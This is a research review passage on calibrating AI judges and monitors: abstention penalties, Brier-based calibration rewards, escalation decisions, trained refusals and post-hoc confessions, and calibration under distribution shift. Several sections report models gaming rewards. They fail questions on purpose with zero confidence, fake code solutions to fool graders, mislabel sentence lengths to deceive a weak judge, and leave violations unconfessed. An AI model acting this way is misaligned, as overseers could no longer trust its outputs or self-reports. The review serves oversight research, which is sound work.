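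In their view, adding a separate honesty test will not solve the problem. If two models know exactly the same things, but one admits when it is unsure and the other always guesses, the guesser ranks higher on all nine benchmarks. Developers compete on those rankings.

### Making wrong answers cost something

Their remedy is a penalty that depends on a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model has a chance *p* of being right, answering earns it on average

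*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above 0 only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which belongs to a threshold of two thirds.) A judge with an 80% chance of being right expects to earn 0.8 − 0.2 × 3, or 0.2, so it should give its verdict. With a 60% chance it expects to lose 0.6, so it should decline.

This is Chow's rule in different units, with *t* equal to 1 − *d*. If a review is a tenth as bad as a wrong verdict, the threshold is 0.9 and the penalty is 9. Some school exams have long used similar penalties.

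The new part of the proposal is to state the threshold in the instructions of ordinary benchmarks. If the penalty is hidden, a model that often abstains and one that rarely does will each score well under some penalties and badly under others. When the instructions state the threshold, a single model can do best at every threshold. An auditor can also ask the same questions at several thresholds and check whether the model makes fewer errors as the penalty rises. Kalai and colleagues call this property *behavioural calibration*. *Nature* has since published a version of the paper as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

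A single threshold, though, shows only whether the model's confidence is above or below it. With a threshold of 0.75, a verdict that is 76% likely to be right looks the same as one that is 99% likely. An operator who wants the model to report its confidence as a number has to base the reward on that number.

### Rewarding an honest number

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) introduces reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, answers it, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty, which is the squared difference between *q* and that 1 or 0. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − *q*)², and a wrong one earns −*q*².

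One might worry that the two parts of the reward conflict. A model could make its confidence perfectly accurate by giving an absurd answer and stating a confidence of 0. The expected reward shows why this does not pay. If the answer has a true chance *p* of being right, the model earns on average

*p* × [1 − (1 − *q*)²] − (1 − *p*) × *q*² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)²

The last term penalizes misstated confidence and is zero only when *q* equals *p*. This leaves an honest model with *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

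If a model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right, its average reward is 0.36 when it reports a confidence of 0.6, but only 0.20 when it claims certainty. Switching to an answer with a 30% chance of being right, and reporting that chance honestly, gives an average reward of 0.09. Giving an absurd answer with a confidence of 0 gives a reward of 0.

The Brier penalty works here because it is bounded. The logarithmic penalty is also a proper scoring rule, but it can outweigh the reward for being right. A model with a 50% chance of success that honestly reports 0.5 loses an average of 0.69 from the penalty and gains an average of only 0.5 from correctness, so it would score higher if it failed on purpose and reported a confidence of 0.

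Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They deleted one of these paragraphs for a third of the questions and both for another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training for correctness, both alone and with a second model trained to estimate the first one's confidence. The last column is an average over six datasets the model was not trained on.

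| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE, unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a second model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

After ordinary training, the model's error rate, ECE and Brier score were all 0.37. A model gets three equal scores like these by claiming to be 100% sure of every answer. RLCR cut the ECE to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy, and did slightly better than the second model, which is expensive to train and run.

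The model improved less at telling right answers from wrong ones. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, and a model with the same accuracy that always stated 62% would have scored 0.235. Much of the fall in ECE therefore came from the model no longer claiming certainty. On unfamiliar datasets, RLCR's ECE was still 0.21, though ordinary training had made ECE worse than it was before training.

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a later comparison that trained three models on mathematics with both methods, found a larger loss of accuracy. RLCR lowered accuracy by 0.6 points for Qwen3-8B, 2 points for Qwen2.5-7B, and 7 points for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The proof that honesty does not reduce accuracy applies to a model that has found the best possible policy, and a limited training run may stop well short of it.

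Their own method also asks the model for its confidence in its reasoning. If the answer is right, they penalize any gap between the two confidences, and if the answer is wrong, they penalize confidence in the reasoning. This recovered more than half of the lost accuracy for the Llama model and lowered its ECE from 0.29 to 0.25. But with the extra penalties, reporting the true probability no longer maximizes the expected reward. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by reporting 40%. Some of the gain in calibration may therefore come from generally lowering confidence, which helps when models start out overconfident. That can't be the whole explanation, since the AUROC for Qwen3-8B also rose, from 0.76 to 0.83 on mathematics.

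*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends the reward to several candidate answers, each with its own confidence. For an underweight patient with a fever who is coughing up blood, the model might list tuberculosis at 0.40, pneumonia at 0.30 and bronchitis at 0.30. On a dataset of medical diagnoses, these lists covered more of the correct diagnoses than separate runs of a model trained with ordinary RLCR (0.77 against 0.65), but the first answer listed was right less often (43% against 55%).

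### When failing on purpose pays

Doubling the Brier penalty to put more weight on calibration can give a model a reason to answer wrongly on purpose. A right answer with reported confidence *q* would then score 1 − 2(1 − *q*)², and a wrong one −2*q*². Honest reporting still scores better than dishonest reporting, but a model that tries its best and has a probability *p* of being right now has an expected score of *p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.3, that is 0.3 − 0.42, or −0.12. The model would score higher, at 0, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

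*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this *confidence reward hacking*. The next table gives the average reward for an honest attempt under three penalties. Where the average is negative, deliberate failure earns a higher reward.

| True chance of being right | Single Brier penalty (RLCR) | Doubled Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
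|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.00 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Tan and colleagues prove that a developer using a proper scoring rule needs to check only one further condition, which is that at a confidence close to 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. Under the doubled penalty, a right answer given with a confidence of 0 earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the reward fails. Under RLCR both earn 0, which only just meets the condition, so any heavier Brier penalty would fail unless the reward for correctness rose with it.

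They then trained small models to see whether the problem arises in practice. One test used a version of HotpotQA with some source passages removed, which made questions harder when the missing passages were relevant. These are the accuracies of Qwen2.5-3B after training.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Single Brier penalty (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
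| Doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The doubled penalty reduced the model's accuracy by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if it gave up on questions it was likely to get wrong. Some of its replies were "Unknown", with a confidence of 0.

The formula predicts when a model has a reason to cheat, but not whether it will. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy under the doubled penalty fell to almost zero at every difficulty level. The model had solved 53% of the easy problems with the ordinary reward, so it must have given up on many problems where trying would have increased its expected reward. On BigMath, another set of mathematics problems, the same reward did no visible harm, even on hard problems that the model solved only 32% of the time. A developer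 who tests a bad reward on only one dataset could easily conclude that it is safe.

Confidence reward hacking matters more for judges that are less likely to succeed at their task. A judge that picks the better of two answers is right half the time even when it guesses, and at *p* = 0.5 the doubled Brier penalty still gives an honest attempt at least as much reward as a deliberate failure. A judge that has to name the first faulty step of a 30-step proof may have a 10% chance of success, so the same reward would favour failing deliberately.

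The threshold rule and RLCR are closely related. A stated confidence of 0.8 can be read as a decision to answer at every threshold below 0.8 and decline at every one above it. Tan and colleagues show that adding up the scores from Kalai and colleagues' rule over all thresholds gives a reward that is safe from this kind of hacking. If each threshold *t* has the weight 2(1 − *t*), the total is exactly the RLCR reward.

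Other weights produce other safe rewards, and the choice affects which mistakes the model tends to make. Giving high thresholds more weight penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. In most of the experiments, models trained with such rewards were less overconfident. A monitor's operator might want that bias, since an overconfident "safe" verdict is usually worse than an unnecessary review. However, the reward with the strongest such bias also lowered accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems to 33%, compared with 51% for RLCR, even though it gives no incentive to fail.

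### Acting on doubt

A truthful confidence report is of little use if the model then makes the wrong decision about whether to go ahead. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) studied that decision in eight models. The models predicted human decisions from real records, such as whether a hotel guest would keep a booking or a lender would approve a loan. Each model then chose whether to act on its prediction or pass the case to a person.

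To separate the decision to escalate from the model's beliefs about itself, the researchers supplied an accuracy figure with each case. For example, they might tell the model that a simple statistical rule was right for 91% of similar applicants. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half of its cases, which was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. Llama 3.3 70B escalated so often that its estimated threshold was above 100%.

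These thresholds had little to do with the models' apparent estimates of their own accuracy. When the researchers left out the accuracy figure, Mixtral 8x7B escalated about as often as when it was told its accuracy was 97%, which made it the most overconfident of the eight models. Yet it also had one of the highest thresholds for acting. Correcting a model's stated confidence may therefore not change its escalation decisions.

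The researchers next told the models that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating, so the best policy was to act only when the chance of being right was above 75%. The table shows how often two models made the right choice.

| Instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
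| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning worked better still. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples that write out the calculation. If the accuracy is 70%, the error rate is 30%. If an error carries four times the penalty of a review, the expected penalty for acting is 1.2 times that of a review, so the model should escalate. After training, it made essentially every decision correctly, including those about film preferences, which the training examples didn't cover.

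The near-perfect score is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers had given the model an accuracy figure, which a judge has trouble supplying. Without that figure, the model made up its own, and its score fell to about 84%. The training had taught it to compare costs but not to estimate its own chance of being right, and a judge would need to do both.

Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EARS*, trained models at the e-commerce company Shopify to say why they were declining. In Shopify's assistant for merchants, a large model acts as coordinator and passes each request to a smaller specialist, which might write a database query. The specialists tended to produce a plausible query even for requests they could not properly handle. The researchers taught them to return one of four reasons instead, along with a short explanation:

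- The request has several possible meanings.
- The meaning is clear, but some necessary information is missing.
- The specialist does not support the operation.
- The request belongs with another specialist.

The coordinator can respond differently to each one, by asking the merchant a question, for instance, or by sending the request elsewhere.

The training examples came from real conversations. People first labelled 1,202 requests, and the researchers revised the judges' instructions until the judges agreed well with those labels. The judges then labelled a much larger set of conversations, and the researchers kept a case as an example of declining only if all the judges chose the same reason. This gave 1,086 examples of declining out of 13,853 in total. The paper calls the judges "calibrated", meaning that their instructions had been revised, not that they gave accurate probabilities.

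The share of requests that the specialists handled correctly rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. That figure counts both good answers and justified refusals, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from better decisions about when to decline. Only 12% of the test requests called for a refusal. Another model judged whether each response was correct, and it agreed with human experts 88% of the time. The specialists learned only the limits that the judges could recognize. If every judge misclassified an impossible request as possible, the training data would contain an attempt to answer it.

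### Confessions

A model can also report on its work afterwards. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a *confession* after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score has no effect on the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a test and admits it keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for the admission.

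On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a share of all cases, not just those in which it misbehaved. If it misbehaved 20% of the time, for example, it would have failed to confess to about one in five of its violations.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that telling the truth is usually easier for a model than deceiving the reward model, even though the reward model can make mistakes. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader with a fake solution. Its answer is then more likely to be rewarded if it fakes the solution. In its confession, however, the model can point to the exact lines that fake the result, which the grader can easily check. If the grader accepts such an admission more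 than half the time, honesty earns more reward on average than another attempt at deception.

In one experiment that supports this, a model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. A weak judge that counted badly scored both the letter and the model's confession. The model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length, and the judge became worse at spotting violations as training went on. But the confessions improved under the same judge, until the model admitted nearly all of its violations.

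In a follow-up analysis, Barak and colleagues compared a model's confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, it was more likely after training to state plainly that it had failed to follow an instruction, whereas before it had often said it was unsure. The exception was a test in which the model had a reason to do badly on purpose, where it often admitted to giving wrong answers but did not give its motive.

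Confessions reveal misconduct better than they reveal incompetence. OpenAI found that nearly all the violations confessions missed occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. A judge that misreads a proof and believes its verdict would not confess the error, because it would be unaware of it.

The argument about easy checking also applies less well to competence. If a judge admits that it skipped an appendix, a grader can confirm this from the transcript, but no particular line would confirm a report that the mathematics may be beyond it. A confession that reports no problems is about as hard to check as the original work. The shift from "unsure" to a definite admission is an improvement when the model has cheated, but "unsure" may be accurate when a judge is at the edge of its ability.

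### What has been tried on judges

Most of this research trained models to answer questions or carry out tasks, and the results may not carry over to judging.

| Research | What the trained model did in the tests | Did it judge other models' work? |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | Nothing, since the rule is a proposal for benchmarks | No |
| Damani and colleagues, Tan and colleagues, Lee and Lee, Puri and colleagues | Answered questions, made diagnoses or wrote code | No |
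| DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju | Predicted human decisions, then acted or escalated | No, though one task was to identify toxic comments by people |
| Xie and colleagues | Handled merchants' requests | No, though judges supplied its training labels |
| OpenAI | Reported on its own answers | Only its own |
| Agnihotri and Kapoor | Judged mathematical answers from another model | Yes |

Radharapu and colleagues' work is another partial exception. They used the Brier score to train probes, which are small classifiers, on judges' activations, but they left the judges unchanged.

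Agnihotri and Kapoor also did not use a reward to make their judge honest. The judge reads a problem and an answer and returns a probability that the answer is correct. The researchers average this probability over both orders of the options "correct" and "incorrect", then adjust it with a formula whose two parameters they fitted on 1,024 labelled answers. The fitted formula changes a raw probability of 0.80 to 0.71, and 0.50 to 0.36. Because the adjustment keeps all scores in the same order, it can improve the judge's calibration but not its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

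They then froze the judge and used its probabilities to train Qwen3-1.7B. On the full set of training problems, the judge's calibration did not break down, even though the model was changing and the labelled answers had come from four other models. Its ECE was 0.074, and its average confidence stayed 4 to 6 points below the model's actual accuracy throughout.

Training with the well-calibrated judge raised the model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for training with the answer key and 72.8% for training with random rewards. The more conventional judge, whose expected calibration error (ECE) was nearly twice as high, produced a model that scored 75.5%, and the difference between the two judges was within the noise. The experiment therefore shows that a well-calibrated judge can replace an answer key on problems of this kind, but it doesn't show that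 calibration was the reason. In 57% of the groups of answers used for training, the answers were all right or all wrong, so the judge could contribute little.

The judge was overconfident on the 1,758 problems that the model mostly failed (28% confidence against 17% accuracy), probably because 36% of the labelled answers had been correct. It was too cautious on the full set, where the success rate was above 36%, and too confident on the hard problems, where the rate was lower. The judge was also overconfident about computer code. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest readjusting it with about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

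The error is more serious than an 11-point gap suggests. With a cut-off of 0.5, the judge approved 65% of the right answers and 9% to 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would approve about 110 of the 170 right ones and 80 of the 830 wrong ones, so roughly four in ten of its approvals would be mistakes. The model still improved slightly with this reward, to 74.1%, compared with 75.3% when the reward came from the answer key. The company that built the judge ran these tests, using only mathematics and one training run for each reward.

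Developers could train a judge with RLCR directly by having it give a verdict and a confidence *q* on cases with known answers. The reward would be 1 − (1 − *q*)² when the verdict matches the label and −*q*² when it doesn't. But the judge would learn to report its chance of matching the label, which may differ from its chance of being right. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a judge that is always right maximizes its expected reward by stating 90% confidence. Errors that the judge shares with the labels are worse, because they train it to be confident in wrong verdicts. This can happen when a language model supplies the labels, since Kalai and colleagues warn that language models used as graders sometimes mark a bluff as correct.

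## Do learned limits hold on tasks the judge was never tested on?

Calibrating a judge requires cases with known answers, but operators most need its confidence estimates on cases where nobody knows the answer. They usually calibrate the judge on one kind of task and use it on another. A laboratory might calibrate its judge on competition mathematics, which comes with answer keys, and then have it grade research proofs. The error-rate guarantees for judges that can decline cases don't cover this, because they assume new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites recent work showing that such guarantees fail under distribution shift unless someone verifies them again.

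New cases can differ from those a judge was tested on in subject, as when a judge calibrated on mathematics starts grading code, or in difficulty within the same subject. The answers can also change because a model is training against the judge and learning what it rewards. A judge's confidence may stay accurate under one of these changes but not under another.

### The order can survive when the probabilities don't

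Suppose a judge estimates the probability that each answer is correct, using only the values 0.9 and 0.1. It gives 0.9 to 90% of right answers and to 10% of wrong ones. The table shows 1,000 answers to a task where half are right, and 1,000 to a harder task where a tenth are right.

| Share of answers right | Answers scored 0.9 | Right among these | Answers scored 0.1 | Right among these | AUROC |
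|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 450 (90%) | 500 | 50 (10%) | 0.90 |
| 10% | 180 | 90 (50%) | 820 | 10 (1%) | 0.90 |

The judge separates right answers from wrong ones equally well on both tasks, as measured by AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, so it doesn't depend on the proportion of right answers. But an operator who accepts every answer scored 0.9 expects one in ten to be wrong, and on the harder task half of them are.

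As with a monitor's scores, this matters when an operator sets a threshold but not when the judge only has to pick the best of several answers. A good AUROC on the new task therefore doesn't show that a threshold will work there.

The same mismatch appears between languages. Developers usually validate multilingual judges by how often they pick the better of two answers. But in *Language-Dependent Miscalibration in Multilingual LLM Evaluators*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues found that the scores judges give single answers shift systematically with the language, so the same threshold can accept very different shares of answers in different languages.

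### Why nobody can guarantee calibration without new labels

An operator moving a judge to a new task usually has labelled answers from the old task, unlabelled answers from the new one, and the judge's scores for both. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that this data is not enough to guarantee calibrated scores.

Suppose two companies use the same judge to assess programs that it can read but not run. The programs look the same at both companies, and the judge gives all of them the same score. The first company runs strict tests that the judge never sees, and 25% of the programs pass. The second runs lenient tests, and 75% pass.

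The old labels, new programs and scores are the same at both companies, so any method for correcting the score must produce the same number for both. If that number is 0.5, it is wrong by 0.25 at each company. Any other number is further from one of the two pass rates. For example, 0.6 is wrong by 0.15 at the second company but by 0.35 at the first. So no method can guarantee an error below 0.25 at both.

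A judge's own competence self-report faces the same limit, since the judge has only the program to go on.

The proof concerns the worst case, and real tasks may rarely differ this much. It rules out a guarantee, but the judge could still make a good guess. The proof also doesn't apply if the judge gets evidence that distinguishes the two companies, such as the tests themselves.

### Assumptions that would be enough

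An operator can get around the proof by assuming something about how the new task relates to the old one. The most common assumption, *covariate shift*, is that the mix of cases has changed but answers to each kind of case are as likely to be right as before. Suppose arithmetic makes up 80% of the labelled answers and geometry 20%, and the proportions are reversed in the new task. The operator can count each labelled arithmetic answer a quarter as much and each geometry answer four times as much. This is called *importance weighting*, and Afrin and Shihab prove that it gives the right result for the new task if the weights are exact.

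The method also requires every kind of new case to appear among the labelled ones. An operator can partly check this by comparing the texts of the new and labelled cases. But checking that the judge is as likely as before to be right on each kind of case requires labels from the new task, which the method was meant to make unnecessary.

A different assumption, *label shift*, is that the share of right answers has changed but right and wrong answers each look the way they did before. The judge in the table meets this condition. When the share of answers it scores 0.9 falls from 50% to 18%, the operator can calculate that only 10% of the new answers are right, then adjust the scores. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) similarly uses a judge's known error rates to estimate a model's accuracy. The paper describes its method as more robust to distribution shift than existing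 approaches.

But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing error rates across models works only if the judge's errors don't depend on which model wrote the answer. Suppose the new answers come from a more persuasive model, and the judge gives 0.9 to 15% of its wrong answers instead of 10%. If 18% of all answers still score 0.9, then only 4% of all answers are right, and an answer scored 0.9 has a 20% chance of being right instead of 50%. The scores alone look the same in both cases. The paper finds that even moderate departures from the assumption can distort accuracy estimates, and that they distort comparisons between models more severely.

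*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes catching this by testing, separately for each model, whether the calibrated scores are too high or too low on average. The test also requires labels.

### An audit of 1,176 transfers

Afrin and Shihab also measured how well corrections carry over between domains in practice. Thirteen judges scored answers in eight domains, including school mathematics, reading comprehension, summarization and code. For each transfer, the researchers fitted a correction to one judge's scores on 24 labelled answers from one domain, then tested it on 24 answers from another. They repeated this for different judges and pairs of domains. Eight of the judges also scored answers from a second model, which brought the total to 1,176 transfers.

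They first asked whether an operator could predict failure from the *accuracy gap*, the difference between the two domains in the share of correct answers. For the main eight judges, the correlation between the gap and how badly a standard correction did was only 0.25, and the data were compatible with no relationship. With the second model's answers, the correlation was 0.09.

The gap can be zero even when a judge's scores are badly wrong. Suppose a judge scores half of the answers 0.25 and half 0.75, and both scores are accurate in the old domain. In the new domain, answers scored 0.75 are right 25% of the time and those scored 0.25 are right 75% of the time. Half of the answers are right in both domains, so the gap is zero, but every score in the new domain is off by 0.5.

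The researchers also built a formal test that rejects a correction only when chance cannot explain the apparent failure. It rejected no corrections on the real data. On synthetic data with 1,024 labels from each domain, it rejected 13% of the corrections whose calibration error exceeded 0.10. A correction that passes this test may therefore still be badly wrong.

A few labels from the new domain were much more useful for fitting a correction than for testing one. The next table covers the 448 transfers with the main eight judges. *Temperature scaling* uses one number to make all scores more or less extreme. *Platt scaling* uses two numbers and can also move the scores up or down. The harm rate is the share of transfers in which the corrected scores had a worse Brier score than the judge's original scores.

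| Correction | Fitted on | Average change in Brier score | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | One old domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature | All seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% |
| Temperature | 16 labels from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt | One old domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt | 16 labels from the new domain | −0.136 | 12% |
| Label shift | One old domain, plus unlabelled scores from the new one | +0.023 | 49% |

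Sixteen new labels cut the harm rate from 13% to 9% with temperature scaling and from 34% to 12% with Platt scaling. Afrin and Shihab emphasize the contrast between 34% and 9%, but that comparison also switches from Platt scaling to temperature scaling.

The uncorrected scores were also very poor. Their average Brier score was 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always stating 50%. The best correction brought this down to 0.243, hardly better than always stating 50%. Much of the benefit probably came from pulling wildly overconfident scores towards the middle, which would help in almost any domain. That would explain why temperature scaling worked nearly as well when it was fitted on a different domain.

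The case for collecting labels in a new domain, rather than reusing a correction from an old one, is stronger for more capable judges. Four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters had an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.299 before correction. Platt scaling fitted on an old domain worsened the scores in 55% of transfers, while sixteen labels from the new domain improved the average to 0.181. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model in the study, the old-domain correction worsened the average score from 0.232 to 0.284. Sixteen new labels improved it to 0.180 and didn't worsen the score in any of the 56 transfers. Some of this gain may come simply from learning what share of answers in the new domain are right.

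The audit is small despite its 1,176 transfers. Each domain had only 40 questions, small models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters wrote all the answers, and twelve of the thirteen judges were small too. The judges also saw a reference answer, so the results provide little evidence about judging without one. The scores may carry over less well in that setting, and the sixteen labels would be harder to get.

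### Comparing cases by a few features

In the audit, adding importance weighting to Platt scaling left the average Brier score unchanged at 0.362. A simple classifier could tell old questions from new ones almost perfectly by their words, which means hardly any labelled cases resembled the new ones. The usual warning sign is a low *effective sample size*, which occurs when a few cases carry most of the weight, but here it was 23.9 out of a possible 24 because the estimated weights were nearly equal. Afrin and Shihab confirmed on synthetic data that their weighting worked when the old and new cases overlapped.

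Two texts almost never match word for word, so a method that compares cases by a few relevant features is more likely to find overlap. *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration*, a 2026 workshop paper, introduces such a method, called Robust Weighted Conformal Inference (RoWCI). *Conformal* methods give each score a range wide enough to contain the true value in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%.

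In the version Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Range-GRPO*, a judge reduces each answer to a *judgment state*, a short description with few possible values. A small model predicts the answer's true score from this state, and the researchers measure its errors on labelled answers. They give more weight to errors from states that are common in the new task, and use the weighted errors to set the width of the range.

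The range can also serve as an abstention. The method treats a new case's own error as possibly infinite and gives that error more weight the rarer the case's state is among the labelled cases. If that weight exceeds 10% of the total, a 90% range must cover the whole scale from 0 to 1. The operator then knows that the labelled cases provide no useful limit on the error.

RoWCI instead assumes that answers in the same state are equally likely to be right in the old and new tasks. Using fewer features makes overlap more likely but this assumption less plausible. For example, the state might record that an answer shows its working and that the judge found no mistake. A school algebra solution and a research proof could share that state, though the judge is much more likely to have missed a mistake in the proof. The workshop paper reports that RoWCI's coverage was closer to the target than that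 of other methods when the model, the way it answered or the topic changed. The impossibility proof still applies, because these results depend on the states capturing what causes the judge's errors.

### A new subject

How well a correction carries over to other subjects also depends on the judge. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted their correction on mathematics and applied it unchanged to answers in four other subjects. They did the same for the more conventional judge built on the same language model. The table gives each judge's ECE.

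| Subject | Calibrated judge, before | Calibrated judge, after | Conventional judge, before | Conventional judge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.115 |
| Following instructions | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.199 | 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| Code | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.211 | 0.233 |

In every subject, the correction helped one judge and hurt the other. It did little more than lower the first judge's scores, which helps wherever that judge starts out overconfident.

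Even this judge had trouble with code. When its uncorrected score was above 0.9, the answer was right 87% to 94% of the time in mathematics, general knowledge and following instructions, but only 74% of the time in code. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute this to missing evidence, since a judge that reads a program without running it can't tell which hidden test will fail. A hundred labelled answers lowered the ECE on code from 0.142 to 0.090.

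Training a model to report its confidence might teach it something more general than a correction to its scores. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. On topics held out from training, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.73, compared with 0.04 for the confidence the untrained models stated.

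The predictions behind this apparent self-knowledge tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data. On more distant questions, they tracked *consistency*, meaning how strongly the model favoured one option over the others, whether or not that option was right. When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on medical questions and tested on unfamiliar medical specialties, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It gave high confidence to many questions where it consistently chose a wrong answer.

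A judge with the same habit would still notice when it was wavering on a new subject, but it would miss its misconceptions, as repeated voting does. This is a guess about judges, because the models in the study answered questions without step-by-step reasoning and did not judge other models' work. Yax and colleagues suspect that a model's consistent errors may be undetectable from its internal signals, because a false belief can produce the same signal as a true one.

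Confidence trained with other methods, including RLCR, also carries over only partly. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains a model to state its confidence before and after reasoning, reduced ECE on two unfamiliar datasets but still left visible errors. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) shows that a test on familiar cases can mislead. One of the methods it compares had a low ECE when the calibration and test questions came from the same source, but did worse than uncorrected token probabilities when they came from different mathematics datasets.

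### Harder tasks

The change that matters most for oversight is a rise in difficulty, because people have answer keys for easier tasks and want judges for harder ones. Its effect is hard to study because harder questions usually differ in other ways too. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem with a test called LifeEval. The model must guess a person's age at death from their sex and an age they have already reached, and state its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The researchers calculated the real probabilities from American life tables, so they could vary the difficulty and keep everything else the same.

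Across eleven models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, guesses had a 92.0% chance of being within 20 years, and the models' average confidence was 80.5%. Guesses had only a 9.6% chance of being within one year, but average confidence was 34.2%. Confidence fell much less than the real probability, so the models went from too cautious on the easy version to badly overconfident on the hard one.

People show the same *hard–easy effect*. The usual explanation is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. If this is also true of judges, a judge calibrated on easier tasks will be overconfident on harder ones, which is worse for oversight than being underconfident.

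Reasoning models did much better. The correlation between their confidence and the real probability averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models. But anyone can see which LifeEval questions are harder, since one year is a narrower target than twenty, while a judge checking a proof with a subtle flaw gets no such hint of the difficulty.

Few researchers have tested whether an actual judge's confidence, calibrated on easier cases, stays calibrated on harder ones. Agnihotri and Kapoor come closest. They found that their judge was overconfident on problems that the model in training mostly failed. Its AUROC on those problems was 0.89, compared with 0.956 on the full set, so it kept most of its ability to rank answers. This is roughly the pattern of the two-score judge, except that Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge also lost some ranking ability.

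Radharapu and colleagues' probes, by contrast, were too cautious on the easier RewardBench. For the judge based on Qwen 32B, the probe's ECE rose from 0.028 on new cases from the benchmark used for training to 0.106 on RewardBench, where the judge's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.027. Overconfidence adds little to ECE when most verdicts are right, so a test on easy cases can make the worse method look better.

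### Answers that adapt to the judge

When a judge is used to train a model, its mistakes affect which cases it sees, because the model learns to produce more of whatever the judge rewards, including wrong answers the judge tends to accept. This doesn't happen when the judge moves to a new subject or to harder problems. The model's answers also keep changing during training, so labels collected early may not describe later ones.

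In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiments, the judge did not accept a growing share of wrong answers as training went on, even on the hard problems. However, the judge was about fifteen times the size of the model being trained, and the runs were short. The conventional judge didn't start giving answers too much reward either, so the test may have been too easy to expose a weak judge.

Lee and colleagues designed *Range-GRPO* for this kind of drift. At each step, the current model writes new answers, and the system uses their judgment states to update the weights and the ranges. It then compares answers by their ranges and gives a comparison less influence on training when the ranges are wide.

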